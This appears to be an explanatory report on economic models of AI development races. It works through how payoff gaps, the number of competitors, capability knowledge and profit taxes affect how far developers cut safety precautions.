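# Prize size and safety-cutting in models of AI development races, and what a profit tax changes

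## The race, the prize and the question about taxes

An AI development race is a contest in which several companies or countries each try to be the first to build a very capable AI system, because they expect whoever gets there first to gain far more than the rest. Testing a system for longer, or delaying its release until outsiders have examined it, gives rivals time to catch up, so every racer has some reason to do less of this work than it would without rivals. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI more acute.

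Economists had models of technological races long before anyone applied them to AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, trace these models back to work from 1979 and 1980 on firms that invest in research to reach an invention before their competitors. In those races, a losing firm loses only money. Models of AI races add the possibility of a disaster that ruins every racer, including the one that caused it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known model of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh's model also includes such a disaster, after which no firm earns anything again. Their starkest example is an AI that improves itself until people lose control of it.

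### Why a careful developer might still rush

One objection is that a developer that would lose everything in a disaster should be careful out of self-preservation, so there should be no reckless racing for a model to explain.

A developer deciding whether to drop one round of tests weighs a slightly higher chance of disaster against a noticeably higher chance of coming first. If coming first is worth much more than coming second, dropping the tests can look worthwhile even to a developer who takes the danger seriously. Keeping them doesn't remove the danger either, since a careless rival who finishes first can cause a disaster that harms everyone. A developer who considers only its own fortunes also ignores the risk it imposes on others. When it accepts another 1% chance of disaster, its rivals and everybody else bear that 1% too, without getting any of the extra chance of winning. Economists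 call this risk to others an externality.

A bigger prize could plausibly make developers more reckless, because there is more to win, or more careful, because there is more to lose. Verbal reasoning alone can't settle the question. To build a formal model, a researcher has to write down what each developer gets in each outcome and how its choices change the odds, and can then work out which effect is larger and under what conditions.

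Models of AI development races simplify a good deal. Each developer is a single "team" that maximises its expected payoff, which is the average of what it would get in each outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. A company with a board, investors and a few thousand employees does not make decisions this way. Nobody knows the true payoffs either, so the numbers below are made up. The results worth having from such models are mostly the ones that still hold when the numbers change.

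### Three outcomes and the payoff gap

For any one team, the race can end in three ways. If the team wins with a harmless system, it receives a payoff W. If a rival wins with a harmless system, the team receives L, which might consist of a smaller share of the market plus its share of the technology's benefits to everyone. If the winner causes a disaster, the team receives D, whether or not it was the winner.

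A payoff is a number for how much the team values an outcome. It includes profit and can also include prestige or fear of what a rival would do with the technology. D is the team's own payoff and does not measure the damage to the world. A team that cares only about its own fortunes could have the same D for a disaster that kills millions as for one that merely bankrupts the industry.

Two differences between these numbers do most of the work. W − L is what a team gains when it wins instead of a rival. W − D is what a winner forfeits if its system turns out to be disastrous. Dividing one by the other gives the payoff gap:

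e = (W − L) / (W − D)

Armstrong and colleagues call this gap "enmity", but two teams that wish each other well still have a large gap if the market leaves little for whoever comes second. If a team does not mind who wins, L equals W and the gap is 0. If a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, L equals D and the gap is 1. A team that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success has a gap above 1, and Armstrong and colleagues leave such teams out of their paper.

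A standard example has two teams with W = 100, L = 20 and D = 0, so that

e = (100 − 20) / (100 − 0) = 0.8.

A team's capability is how far it can get without cutting safety. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and the capability range μ, with every value equally likely. In the standard example, μ = 1.

The payoff gap, e, is the highest risk of disaster that a team would accept to turn a certain, safe defeat into a victory. Suppose the gap is 0.8, with payoffs of W = 100 for winning, L = 20 for losing and D = 0 for disaster. A team knows that it is about to lose to a rival whose system is harmless, and it finds a shortcut that would make it the winner at some risk of disaster. Winning with an 80% chance of disaster is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20, the same as losing, so the team would take the shortcut at any risk below 80%. In general, let s be the safety level, the probability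 that the winning team's AI causes no disaster. The team is indifferent when sW + (1 − s)D = L, which gives s = (L − D) / (W − D) = 1 − e, so the risk 1 − s equals e.

If L rises to 80, the gap falls to 0.2, and the team refuses any shortcut with a risk above 20%. A careless rival makes the team willing to take more risk. If the rival's system has only an even chance of being harmless, losing is worth an average of 10 instead of 20 in the standard example, and the team would accept a risk of up to 90%.

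### When both teams choose

A real rival also makes choices, and one team's best choice may depend on what the other does. Game theorists handle this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In an invented case much cruder than any of the published models, two equally capable teams have the payoffs of the standard example. Each can be careful, with a safety level of 1, or hasty, with a safety level of 0.8. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one is hasty, it always finishes first.

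| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 60 each | A gets 16, B gets 80 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 80, B gets 16 | 48 each |

If both teams are careful, each expects half of 100 plus half of 20, or 60. If only one is hasty, it expects 0.8 × 100 = 80 and its rival expects 0.8 × 20 = 16. If both are hasty, each expects 0.8 × 60 = 48.

When both teams are careful, each has a payoff of 60. If A turns hasty, its payoff rises to 80 and B's falls to 16. B can then raise its payoff to 48 by turning hasty too. Neither team gains by returning to caution alone, because its payoff would drop from 48 to 16. Both hasty is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both teams would be better off if both were careful, and the risk of disaster would be zero instead of 20%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for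 safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the position of the AI companies.

If L is 80 and everything else stays the same, two careful teams expect 90 each, while a team that is hasty alone still gets 80, so neither gains by being the first to rush. Both teams being careful is now a Nash equilibrium. Both being hasty is still one too, because each team then gets 72 and would get only 64 by turning careful alone. Each team will be careful if it expects the other to be, so the outcome depends on trust. In this game, a team gains by rushing against a careful rival when the extra risk of disaster is less than half the payoff gap, measured as a share of the winner's payoff. The extra risk is 0.2 in both cases, while half the gap is 0.4 in the standard example and 0.1 when L is 80.

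Armstrong and colleagues allow any safety level between 0 and 1. They suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other.

Leading developers describe their situation in terms close to the case with L at 80. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September the chief executives of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). These statements are weak evidence, because a developer in a true prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow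 down, and would then be tempted not to do so itself. Anthropic has taken a small step beyond such statements by voluntarily delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026).

### Two ways to tax the prize

If developers cut safety because winning the race is worth much more than losing it, a government might try to narrow that gap with a tool it already has, a tax on profits. Profits appear in company accounts, while the care that went into an AI system mostly does not, so a tax could in principle change the incentive to rush without officials having to judge how safe a system is.

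A proportional tax takes the same share of every profit. At a rate of t = 0.25, it takes 25 from a profit of 100 and 5 from a profit of 20.

A progressive tax takes a larger share of larger profits. For example, a 50% levy on profit above 50 takes 25 from a profit of 100 and nothing from a profit of 20.

If the payoffs in the standard example are profits, both taxes collect 25 from the winner, but they affect the loser differently. The Windfall Clause is a promise AI firms make in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. It affects the winner in much the same way as the progressive tax, except that the firms impose it on themselves.

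Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax in the United States, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits from the infrastructure behind AI and from products that distribute it. For a developer without profits, a tax on the prize can only work by changing how much the firm and its investors expect to keep if it wins. The race models already treat the prize this way, as something a team looks forward to while it decides how careful to be.

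### The prize as reward and as stake

A tax on the winner does not necessarily calm the race, even though a smaller prize is less worth rushing for. The winner's payoff, W, appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the payoff gap. It is both the reward for finishing first and what the winner loses if its system causes a disaster.

If W falls by 10 in the standard example while L and D stay the same, the gain from beating a rival falls from 80 to 70, which weakens the motive to rush. The winner's loss from a disaster also falls, from 100 to 90, which weakens the motive to be careful. In the extreme, a tax that took all profits from winners and losers alike would leave the teams with no financial reason to hurry or to avoid a disaster, and the safety of whatever they built would depend on the other things they cared about.

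So the direction of the effect is not obvious. It depends on which motive shrinks faster, and therefore on L and D as much as on W. A government could take the same 25 from the winner and leave the loser alone, tax the loser at the same rate, or give the winner's 25 to the loser, and each version would change the race differently. The size of the prize could also matter apart from the ratio, if a large prize attracts more teams or if careful work costs money that only a large prize would repay.

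## How a payoff gap leads teams to cut safety

How far a team cuts its precautions depends on how much closer the cut would bring it to first place. Armstrong and colleagues model this trade-off with one subtraction and one random draw, which is simple enough to solve for the safety level each team chooses.

### The rules of the race

Each of the n teams has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If a team with a capability of 0.7 takes every precaution (s = 1), it scores −0.3. A less capable team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.2 scores 0.3 and wins.

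The risk of a disaster is then 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The losers' precautions have no effect, so the chance of a disaster in this example is 80% even though the stronger team was as careful as it could be.

Taking full precautions always lowers a team's score by one point, and the capability range μ determines how much that point matters. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution raises a team's score by the full difference in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 10, it raises the score by only a tenth of that difference, so recklessness rarely makes up for a lack of skill. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ as how hard the AI is to build relative to how hard it is to make fully safe.

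Armstrong and colleagues also rescale the payoffs by subtracting D from each and dividing by W − D. A safe win becomes 1, a rival's safe win becomes (L − D) / (W − D), which equals 1 − e, and a disaster becomes 0. In the standard example, payoffs of 100, 20 and 0 become 1, 0.2 and 0. The rescaling doesn't change any team's best choice, just as switching from miles to kilometres doesn't change which route is shortest.

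### When no team knows who is ahead

In the simplest version, the teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real position of AI researchers, who knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Teams that know more usually behave more dangerously.

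Since all the teams are in the same position, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. To check whether a given s is an equilibrium, suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε while the others keep theirs at s.

The cut raises every score the team might get by ε. Its possible scores cover a range of width μ, and the whole range now sits slightly higher. This amounts to taking the bottom slice of the range, where the team was almost certain to lose, and putting it on top, where nobody can beat it. The slice holds a share ε/μ of the probability, so the team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. (There is also a much smaller correction, which vanishes as the cut shrinks.)

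Each extra win replaces a defeat. A win is worth s on the rescaled payoffs because the AI is harmless with probability s. A defeat is worth (1 − e)s because the rival's AI is no safer. The difference is s·e, so the safety cut gains the team s·e·ε/μ.

Cutting safety lowers the team's expected payoff in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. In each of them the team runs an extra risk ε of losing a payoff of 1, so its expected loss is ε/n.

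The cut pays if s·e/μ is larger than 1/n, and raising safety pays if it is smaller. The teams stop adjusting when the two are equal:

s = μ / (en) if μ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise.

The probability of a disaster is 1 − s, which equals 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en and zero otherwise. When μ is at least en, a team gains no more from cutting safety than it loses, even at full safety, so no team makes the first cut.

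Teams stop cutting safety before it reaches zero because the gain from finishing first depends on the safety level, s. As all the teams become less careful, finishing first is worth less, because the winner will probably cause a disaster. At some point, a little more speed isn't worth the added risk.

In the standard example, with two teams, μ = 1 and a payoff gap of 0.8, the formula gives s = 1 / (0.8 × 2) = 0.625 and a disaster risk of 37.5%. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case, so the figures here are calculated from their rules.

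If both teams are fully careful, each expects a payoff of 60. If one team alone cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 61.65, so full safety is not an equilibrium. If both teams are at 0.625, each expects 37.5. A team that then cut its safety by 0.1 would expect 36.3, and one that raised it by 0.1 would expect 36.8, so both stay where they are, much worse off than if they had both been fully careful.

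The teams could reach a safety level of 0.625 through a series of steps that each look reasonable. If B is fully careful, A's best reply is a safety level of about 0.89. B's best reply to that is about 0.81, A's next reply is about 0.75, and B's is about 0.71. The steps get smaller as both teams approach 0.625.

If the payoff for coming second rises from 20 to 50, the gap falls to 0.5. Then en = 1, which equals μ, and both teams choose full safety. The risk falls from 37.5% to zero, although the winner still gets twice as much as the loser, and it stays at zero if the gap narrows further.

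Narrowing the gap by the same amount lowers the risk more when the gap is already small. Going from 1 to 0.9 lowers the risk from 50% to 44.4%, while going from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers it from 16.7% to zero. A policy that slightly narrows a very large gap may therefore lower the risk only a little, even if it works as intended.

### More teams and a wider capability range

The disaster risk rises with the number of teams and falls as the capability range widens. These figures again come from the no-information formula:

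| Number of teams | e = 0.8, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 0.8, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 80% | 75% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and a cut in safety does harm only if the team that made it wins. With two teams that happens half the time, and with ten teams one time in ten, but the cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ in both cases. Adding teams therefore reduces the harm a team can expect from its own carelessness without reducing the benefit.

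Adding teams also makes it harder to make the race safe by treating losers better. Full safety requires a gap no larger than μ/n. With W = 100, D = 0 and μ = 1, two teams are fully careful if the loser gets at least 50. With five teams, each loser must get at least 80, and with ten, at least 90. Armstrong and colleagues think the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge.

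Other models largely support the concern about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

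When the capability range μ is wider, cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by less. With μ = 2, the same cut improves that chance by half as much as with μ = 1, which is enough to remove the risk in the standard example. As μ approaches zero, skill hardly matters and the smallest cut can decide the race, so the only equilibrium is to take no precautions, even if the payoff gap is small.

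Armstrong and colleagues see little that anyone can do about μ, since it depends mostly on the technology. Their one suggestion is to direct research towards kinds of AI in which taking risks gains a developer little time.

### What "enmity" covers

Armstrong and colleagues call the payoff gap enmity. Bova and colleagues later explained an enmity of 0.4 as meaning that a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. If W = 100 and D = 0, then L = 60, so compared with winning, losing lowers the firm's payoff by 40 and a disaster lowers it by 100. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) apply the model to two states developing a dangerous military technology and describe enmity as the opportunity cost of losing.

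Armstrong and colleagues treat gaps above 1 as beyond the scope of their paper, which also simplifies the problem. When the gap is below 1, every losing team is better off if the winner was careful, so all the teams share an interest in avoiding a disaster. That shared interest would disappear above 1, because a losing team would then prefer the winner to take risks.

To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Sharing discoveries or the results of a joint project would raise what a losing team gets. Trust and common aims change how a team feels about a rival's success, which is probably harder to bring about from outside. Armstrong and colleagues add that teams on better terms could also agree to be more careful than the equilibrium requires, which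 would matter most when μ is low.

Gan examines an extreme form of sharing, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and the labs slow down to the pace they would choose together. Gan points out that real releases fall short of this because they are delayed, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish.

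### Why doubling every payoff changes nothing

In terms of the original payoffs, a team that cuts safety by ε gains s(W − L)ε/μ and loses (W − D)ε/n. Doubling W, L and D doubles both, so the team makes the same choice. The standard example becomes W = 200, L = 40 and D = 0, and the gap is 160/200, still 0.8. A race for a billion dollars and a race for a trillion are equally dangerous if the loser's share and the loss from a disaster grow in proportion. Adding the same amount to all three payoffs also leaves the choice unchanged, because both expressions depend only on differences between payoffs.

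Bova and colleagues rely on this property when they add a Windfall Clause to the model. Part of the clause's effect is to multiply the winner's and the losers' payoffs by the same factor, and this scaling does not affect safety.

A larger prize does raise the risk if only the winner's payoff grows. With L = 20 and D = 0, raising W from 100 to 200 widens the gap from 0.8 to 0.9 and raises the risk from 37.5% to 44.4%. With W = 1,000, the gap is 0.98 and the risk is 49%. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk cannot exceed 50% however large W becomes, because the gap cannot exceed 1. A modest prize therefore already produces most of the maximum risk when the loser gets little of it.

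The loss from a disaster may not grow with the market either, in which case a larger market can make the race more dangerous. Suppose a team's leaders fear for their own lives, so D = −100 while W = 100 and L = 20. The gap is 80/200, or 0.4, and two such teams with μ = 1 are fully careful. If the market doubles, W and L become 200 and 40, but D stays at −100 because the leaders don't fear death any more than before. The gap rises to 160/300, about 0.53, and the disaster risk rises from zero to about 6%.

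Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They let a disaster do more harm than winning does good, which the payoff gap already allows for, although they present it as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. If a safe win is worth 1, a defeat 0 and a disaster −1, the gap is 0.5, and if a disaster is worth −4, the gap is 0.2. Their conditions for a pause can also be rewritten with the gap as the only payoff term.

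### What the result rests on

The formula s = μ/(en) depends on assumptions that later models have dropped one or two at a time.

Without luck, the team with the highest score wins for certain, and only its precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a higher score makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Their no-information formula for two states multiplies en by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as luck becomes more important. In the standard example, teams return to full safety once that number is 0.625 or less. This is encouraging for a field where nobody is sure which approach will work, because a small cut in safety then does little to improve a team's chance of winning.

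They also let the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster, which makes the race more dangerous. The more the loser's choices affect the outcome, the less each state's own precautions protect it. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams also share a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed before anyone has won.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, so no team can respond to a rival slowing down by slowing down too. Fudenberg and Koh let firms decide when to stop, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) firms choose their speed at every moment.

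Teams in the original model can also pick any safety level. Roussel and colleagues allow only a perfectly safe pause or a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, arguing that governments make coarser choices. This produces two situations that they do not find in the original model. In one, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. In the other, the leading state pauses out of caution and the one behind races to overtake it.

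A race model may assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team. Bova and colleagues note that such a disaster need not mean extinction, since an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also ruin every firm. But many accidents would hurt mainly the company responsible. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety, and the players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also face a private risk. If the players in that experiment's game could only be always safe or always unsafe, the only equilibrium would be for everyone to be unsafe when the maximum risk is below about 51.5%, and for everyone to be safe when it is above about 92%. Between those values, both are equilibria.

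In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms may also keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot leave the race.

Finally, the model assumes that safety slows a team down but costs no money. The first half of this assumption has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a firm that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. This account of the incentive is plausible, but it doesn't show how much a given precaution slows a team down. The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit.

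Testers and computing power are expensive, so a model that leaves out spending is harder to defend. In *To regulate or not*, a careful developer is slower and also pays a cost that a careless one avoids. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) treats the race as an all-pay contest, in which losers do not get back what they spent. Once teams spend money, doubling the prize changes their choices unless their costs double as well.

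## How knowledge of rivals' capabilities changes the risk

The 37.5% risk in the standard example applies when neither team knows how capable it is. A developer that has trained several generations of models knows more than that, and it can also look at what its rivals have released. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information), keeping the payoffs, scoring and spread of capabilities the same. In the standard example, the risk rises to 63% with private information and 59% with public information.

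### Teams that know only their own capability

A team can now choose its safety level based on its capability. Armstrong and colleagues look for a rule s(x), the safety level of a team with capability x, that each team would follow as long as the others do. They assume that a more capable team always gets a higher score, because otherwise it would do better to discard some of its capability. The most capable team therefore always wins. With two teams, a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ, the chance that its rival is less capable.

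If this team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its score rises by ε. A rival that is more capable by δ scores only δ(1 − s′) higher, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, because the rival uses part of its advantage for extra precautions. The team therefore now beats every rival that is up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable, and its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − s′)μ).

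Turning a defeat into a win is worth s·e, as it was when nobody knew anything. The cost is the extra risk ε in the races that the team would have won anyway, which are now a share x/μ of the total. The gain and the cost balance when

s·e / (1 − s′) = x.

A safety level proportional to capability solves this equation. If s = kx, then s′ = k and k = 1/(1 + e). With n teams, there are n − 1 rivals to overtake, which multiplies the left-hand side by n − 1, and the solution becomes

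s(x) = x / (en − e + 1) if x is below en − e + 1, and s(x) = 1 otherwise.

In the standard example, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s(x) = x/1.8, so a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.5 and one with 0.3 chooses about 0.17. The stronger team is more careful because it expects to win 90% of its races, so it would usually bear the risk of a cut in safety. The weaker team expects to lose, so it has little to lose by cutting safety.

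The winner is the most capable of n teams, and its capability averages nμ/(n + 1). Averaging 1 − s over all possible winners gives a disaster risk of

1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, and

(en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

With two teams and μ = 1, the winner's capability averages two thirds. Dividing that by 1.8 gives an average safety level of 0.37, so the risk is 63%.

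### Teams that know everyone's capability

When all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the lead Δ, the distance between the top team and the runner-up. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.7 and the runner-up has 0.5, so that Δ = 0.2, and both have the payoffs of the standard example. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2. Winning that way is worth about 0.2 × 100 = 20, while staying behind is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the runner-up overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.25, the runner-up has to go below 0.05 to win. That is worth at most 5, and staying behind is worth 0.25 × 20 = 5, so the runner-up no longer gains by trying.

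In general, the runner-up needs a safety level below s − Δ to overtake a leader whose safety level is s. On the rescaled payoffs, winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking if e·s ≤ Δ, so the leader is secure at any safety level up to Δ/e. If the lead Δ is at least as large as the payoff gap e, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

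This argument sets an upper limit on the leader's safety. Armstrong and colleagues reasonably take this limit as the outcome, because a leader that is sure to win wants to be as careful as it can. But their rules also allow worse outcomes, which they do not discuss. In the example, suppose the runner-up takes no precautions, the leader chooses 0.2, and a tie goes to the leader. The leader would lose if it were any more careful, and the runner-up has no safety left to cut, so neither can gain by changing alone. With two teams, every safety level for the leader from Δ up to Δ/e (or up to 1, if Δ/e exceeds 1) can be a Nash equilibrium in this way. If leaders always ended up at the bottom of that range, the risk with μ = 1 would be 67% whatever the payoff gap, so narrowing the gap would not reduce it.

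Emery-Xu and colleagues later gave a reason to expect the upper limit. They prove that the public-information race has only one equilibrium when luck affects the outcome, and that as luck disappears, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e. The runner-up's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e, and at those limits the two teams have equal scores.

With the leader at the limit, the risk depends on how large leads tend to be. The average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1), which gives a disaster risk of

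1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) if μ is below e, and

1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

The last term corrects for races with a lead larger than e, because the leader's safety cannot exceed 1. In the standard example, the average lead is a third and the risk is 59%.

### The same gap with different knowledge

Putting two teams and μ = 1 into the formulas gives these disaster risks:

| Payoff gap | No information | Private information | Public information |
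|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

Raising the loser's payoff to narrow the gap from 0.8 to 0.5 eliminates the risk if the teams know nothing about capabilities. It cuts the risk by 17 percentage points if they know everyone's capabilities, and by only 7 points if each knows just its own. The no-information formula would therefore greatly overstate the policy's benefit if real developers had a fair idea of their own capabilities.

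When neither team knows either team's capability, an even chance of winning gives both a reason to be careful. Once teams know their own capability, weak teams learn they will probably lose, and most of that reason disappears.

The stronger teams could in principle make up for this by being more careful, and they are more careful than the weak ones, but using their advantage for safety moves the scores closer together. With a gap of 0.8, scores that would otherwise be spread over a range of 1 lie within a range of 0.44, so cutting safety by 0.01 improves a team's chance of winning by 2.25 percentage points instead of 1. With a gap of 0.5, the same cut improves the chance by 3 points. Even the most capable team possible therefore keeps its safety level at 0.56 in the standard example, although it is certain to win if it follows the rule.

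Knowledge of capabilities hurts the teams as well as the public. In the standard example, each team's expected payoff is 37.5 when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, about 25 with public information and about 22 with private information. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's 2011 term for harm that comes from knowledge. They conclude that teams would "be better off not knowing" how capable they and their rivals are.

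Whether public or private information is worse depends on the payoff gap e and the capability range μ. With public information, the danger is concentrated in close races. If e = 0.2 and μ = 1, the leader is more than 0.2 ahead in 64% of races, and in those races it takes full precautions. A team that knows only its own capability cannot tell when it is that far ahead, and its safety level never exceeds 0.83. Public information is therefore safer when e and μ are both small.

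As the capability range μ grows, private information becomes safer than public information. With private information, a winner is dangerous only if its capability is low, which means all its rivals are weak too, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public information, a race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, however capable they are, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ. At a gap of 0.8, the two kinds of information are equally risky for two teams when μ is about 1.54. At μ = 2, the risk is 27% with private information and 35% with public information, and at μ = 4 it is 7% and 19%. Teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions at both values of μ.

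More teams usually make a race more dangerous, but by the same reasoning they can make it safer when information is private and capabilities vary widely, because a weak team is then less likely to win. For a gap of 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula gives a risk of 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, whereas with public information the risk rises from 10% to 22%. Armstrong and colleagues see little practical use in this, because anyone who split up a team would have to make the parts forget each other's capabilities.

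They suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it secret otherwise. But they add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach agreements. Learning about rivals' capabilities could also undermine a promise teams had already made, though Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to abandon a Windfall Clause after learning who was ahead.

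### A gap close to zero

The private-information formula gives a surprisingly high risk when the payoff gap, e, is tiny. As e approaches zero, the safety level s(x) approaches x in the two-team example, and the risk approaches one third. Suppose a win is worth 100, a defeat 99 and a disaster 0, so e is 0.01. Defeat is almost as good as winning, yet the formula still gives a risk of 34%. The risk is 1% with public information and zero with no information. Armstrong and colleagues do not mention this limit, which comes from putting small gaps into their formula.

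When the gap is exactly zero and every team takes full precautions, cutting safety can only add risk, so no team does it and there is no danger. The risk therefore drops suddenly from about a third to zero when a tiny gap closes completely.

The jump happens because the scores are so close together. With a gap of 0.01, they all lie between 0 and 0.01. A team with a capability of 0.5 has a safety level of about 0.5, and if it raised this to 0.51, its score would drop below every other team's. It would then lose every race, even against a rival with a capability and safety level of 0.1. Its expected payoff would fall from about 61.5 to 49, almost entirely because the winner would on average be less careful. The team therefore holds back on safety mainly to keep a less careful team from winning.

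Every team would be much better off if all of them took full precautions, but at a gap of 0.01 this doesn't last. A team with a capability below 0.01 wins less than 1% of its races, so it gains slightly by cutting safety. Teams just above it then have a reason to cut safety too, and the cuts spread to more capable teams. In practice, hardly any team would notice the tiny initial gain, and a small element of chance in the race is enough to prevent the cuts from starting.

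### When the better team can lose

In the race that Emery-Xu and colleagues model, a state that outscores its rival by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m·d)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time at m = 6 and 88% of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the same as Armstrong's.

Some of the earlier results still hold. When each state knows only its own capability, a more capable state still ends up with a higher score, and Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this instead of assuming it. Their private-information rule also approaches x/(1 + e) as the role of luck shrinks to zero. The danger is never greater when states know no one's capability than when each knows its own, and a narrower payoff gap never lowers safety, whatever the states know. When the payoff gap is large and the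 race is decisive, public information is still more dangerous than private information.

This ranking does not hold in general for bitter rivals. In the plotted case, where the payoff gap is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, Armstrong's formulas give the same risk for private and public information, 49.5%. With a moderate amount of luck, public information is more dangerous when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. Two close rivals who know each other's capabilities have nearly equal scores, so luck has the most effect on who wins. As m falls, cutting safety quickly becomes less useful to them, and both become more careful. States that know only their own capability usually have scores further apart, and they respond more slowly.

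Luck also removes the odd result for tiny gaps. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' private-information formula, even the weakest state takes full precautions if m times the payoff gap is 1 or less. For m = 20, a gap of 0.05 therefore eliminates the risk, while Armstrong's formula would leave it at 37%. They do not make this calculation, but it matters for policies that target the payoff gap, because it means that narrowing the gap can eliminate the risk even when teams know their own strength.

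One of their results seems to contain a slip. For a race without luck, they say public information is more dangerous than private information when μ is above ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e). When μ is at least e + 1, Armstrong's formulas give a square instead of the cube. With e = 0.8 and μ = 2, private information would be more dangerous under the printed condition, but the risk is 27% with private information and 35% with public information. This doesn't affect their argument about luck.

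*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reduces the revised finding to the rule that public knowledge of capabilities lowers risk unless the rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. The rule fairly summarizes the direction of the effect, but the threshold of 6 comes from a numerical simulation with one payoff gap and one capability range, and other values would change it.

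Nobody has measured how decisive the race to build advanced AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, m, to be high when a new technology refines an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States then spent heavily to build the bomb quickly. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities that was safe earlier in the race could become dangerous in the final stage, when developers know what to build and who is close to building it.

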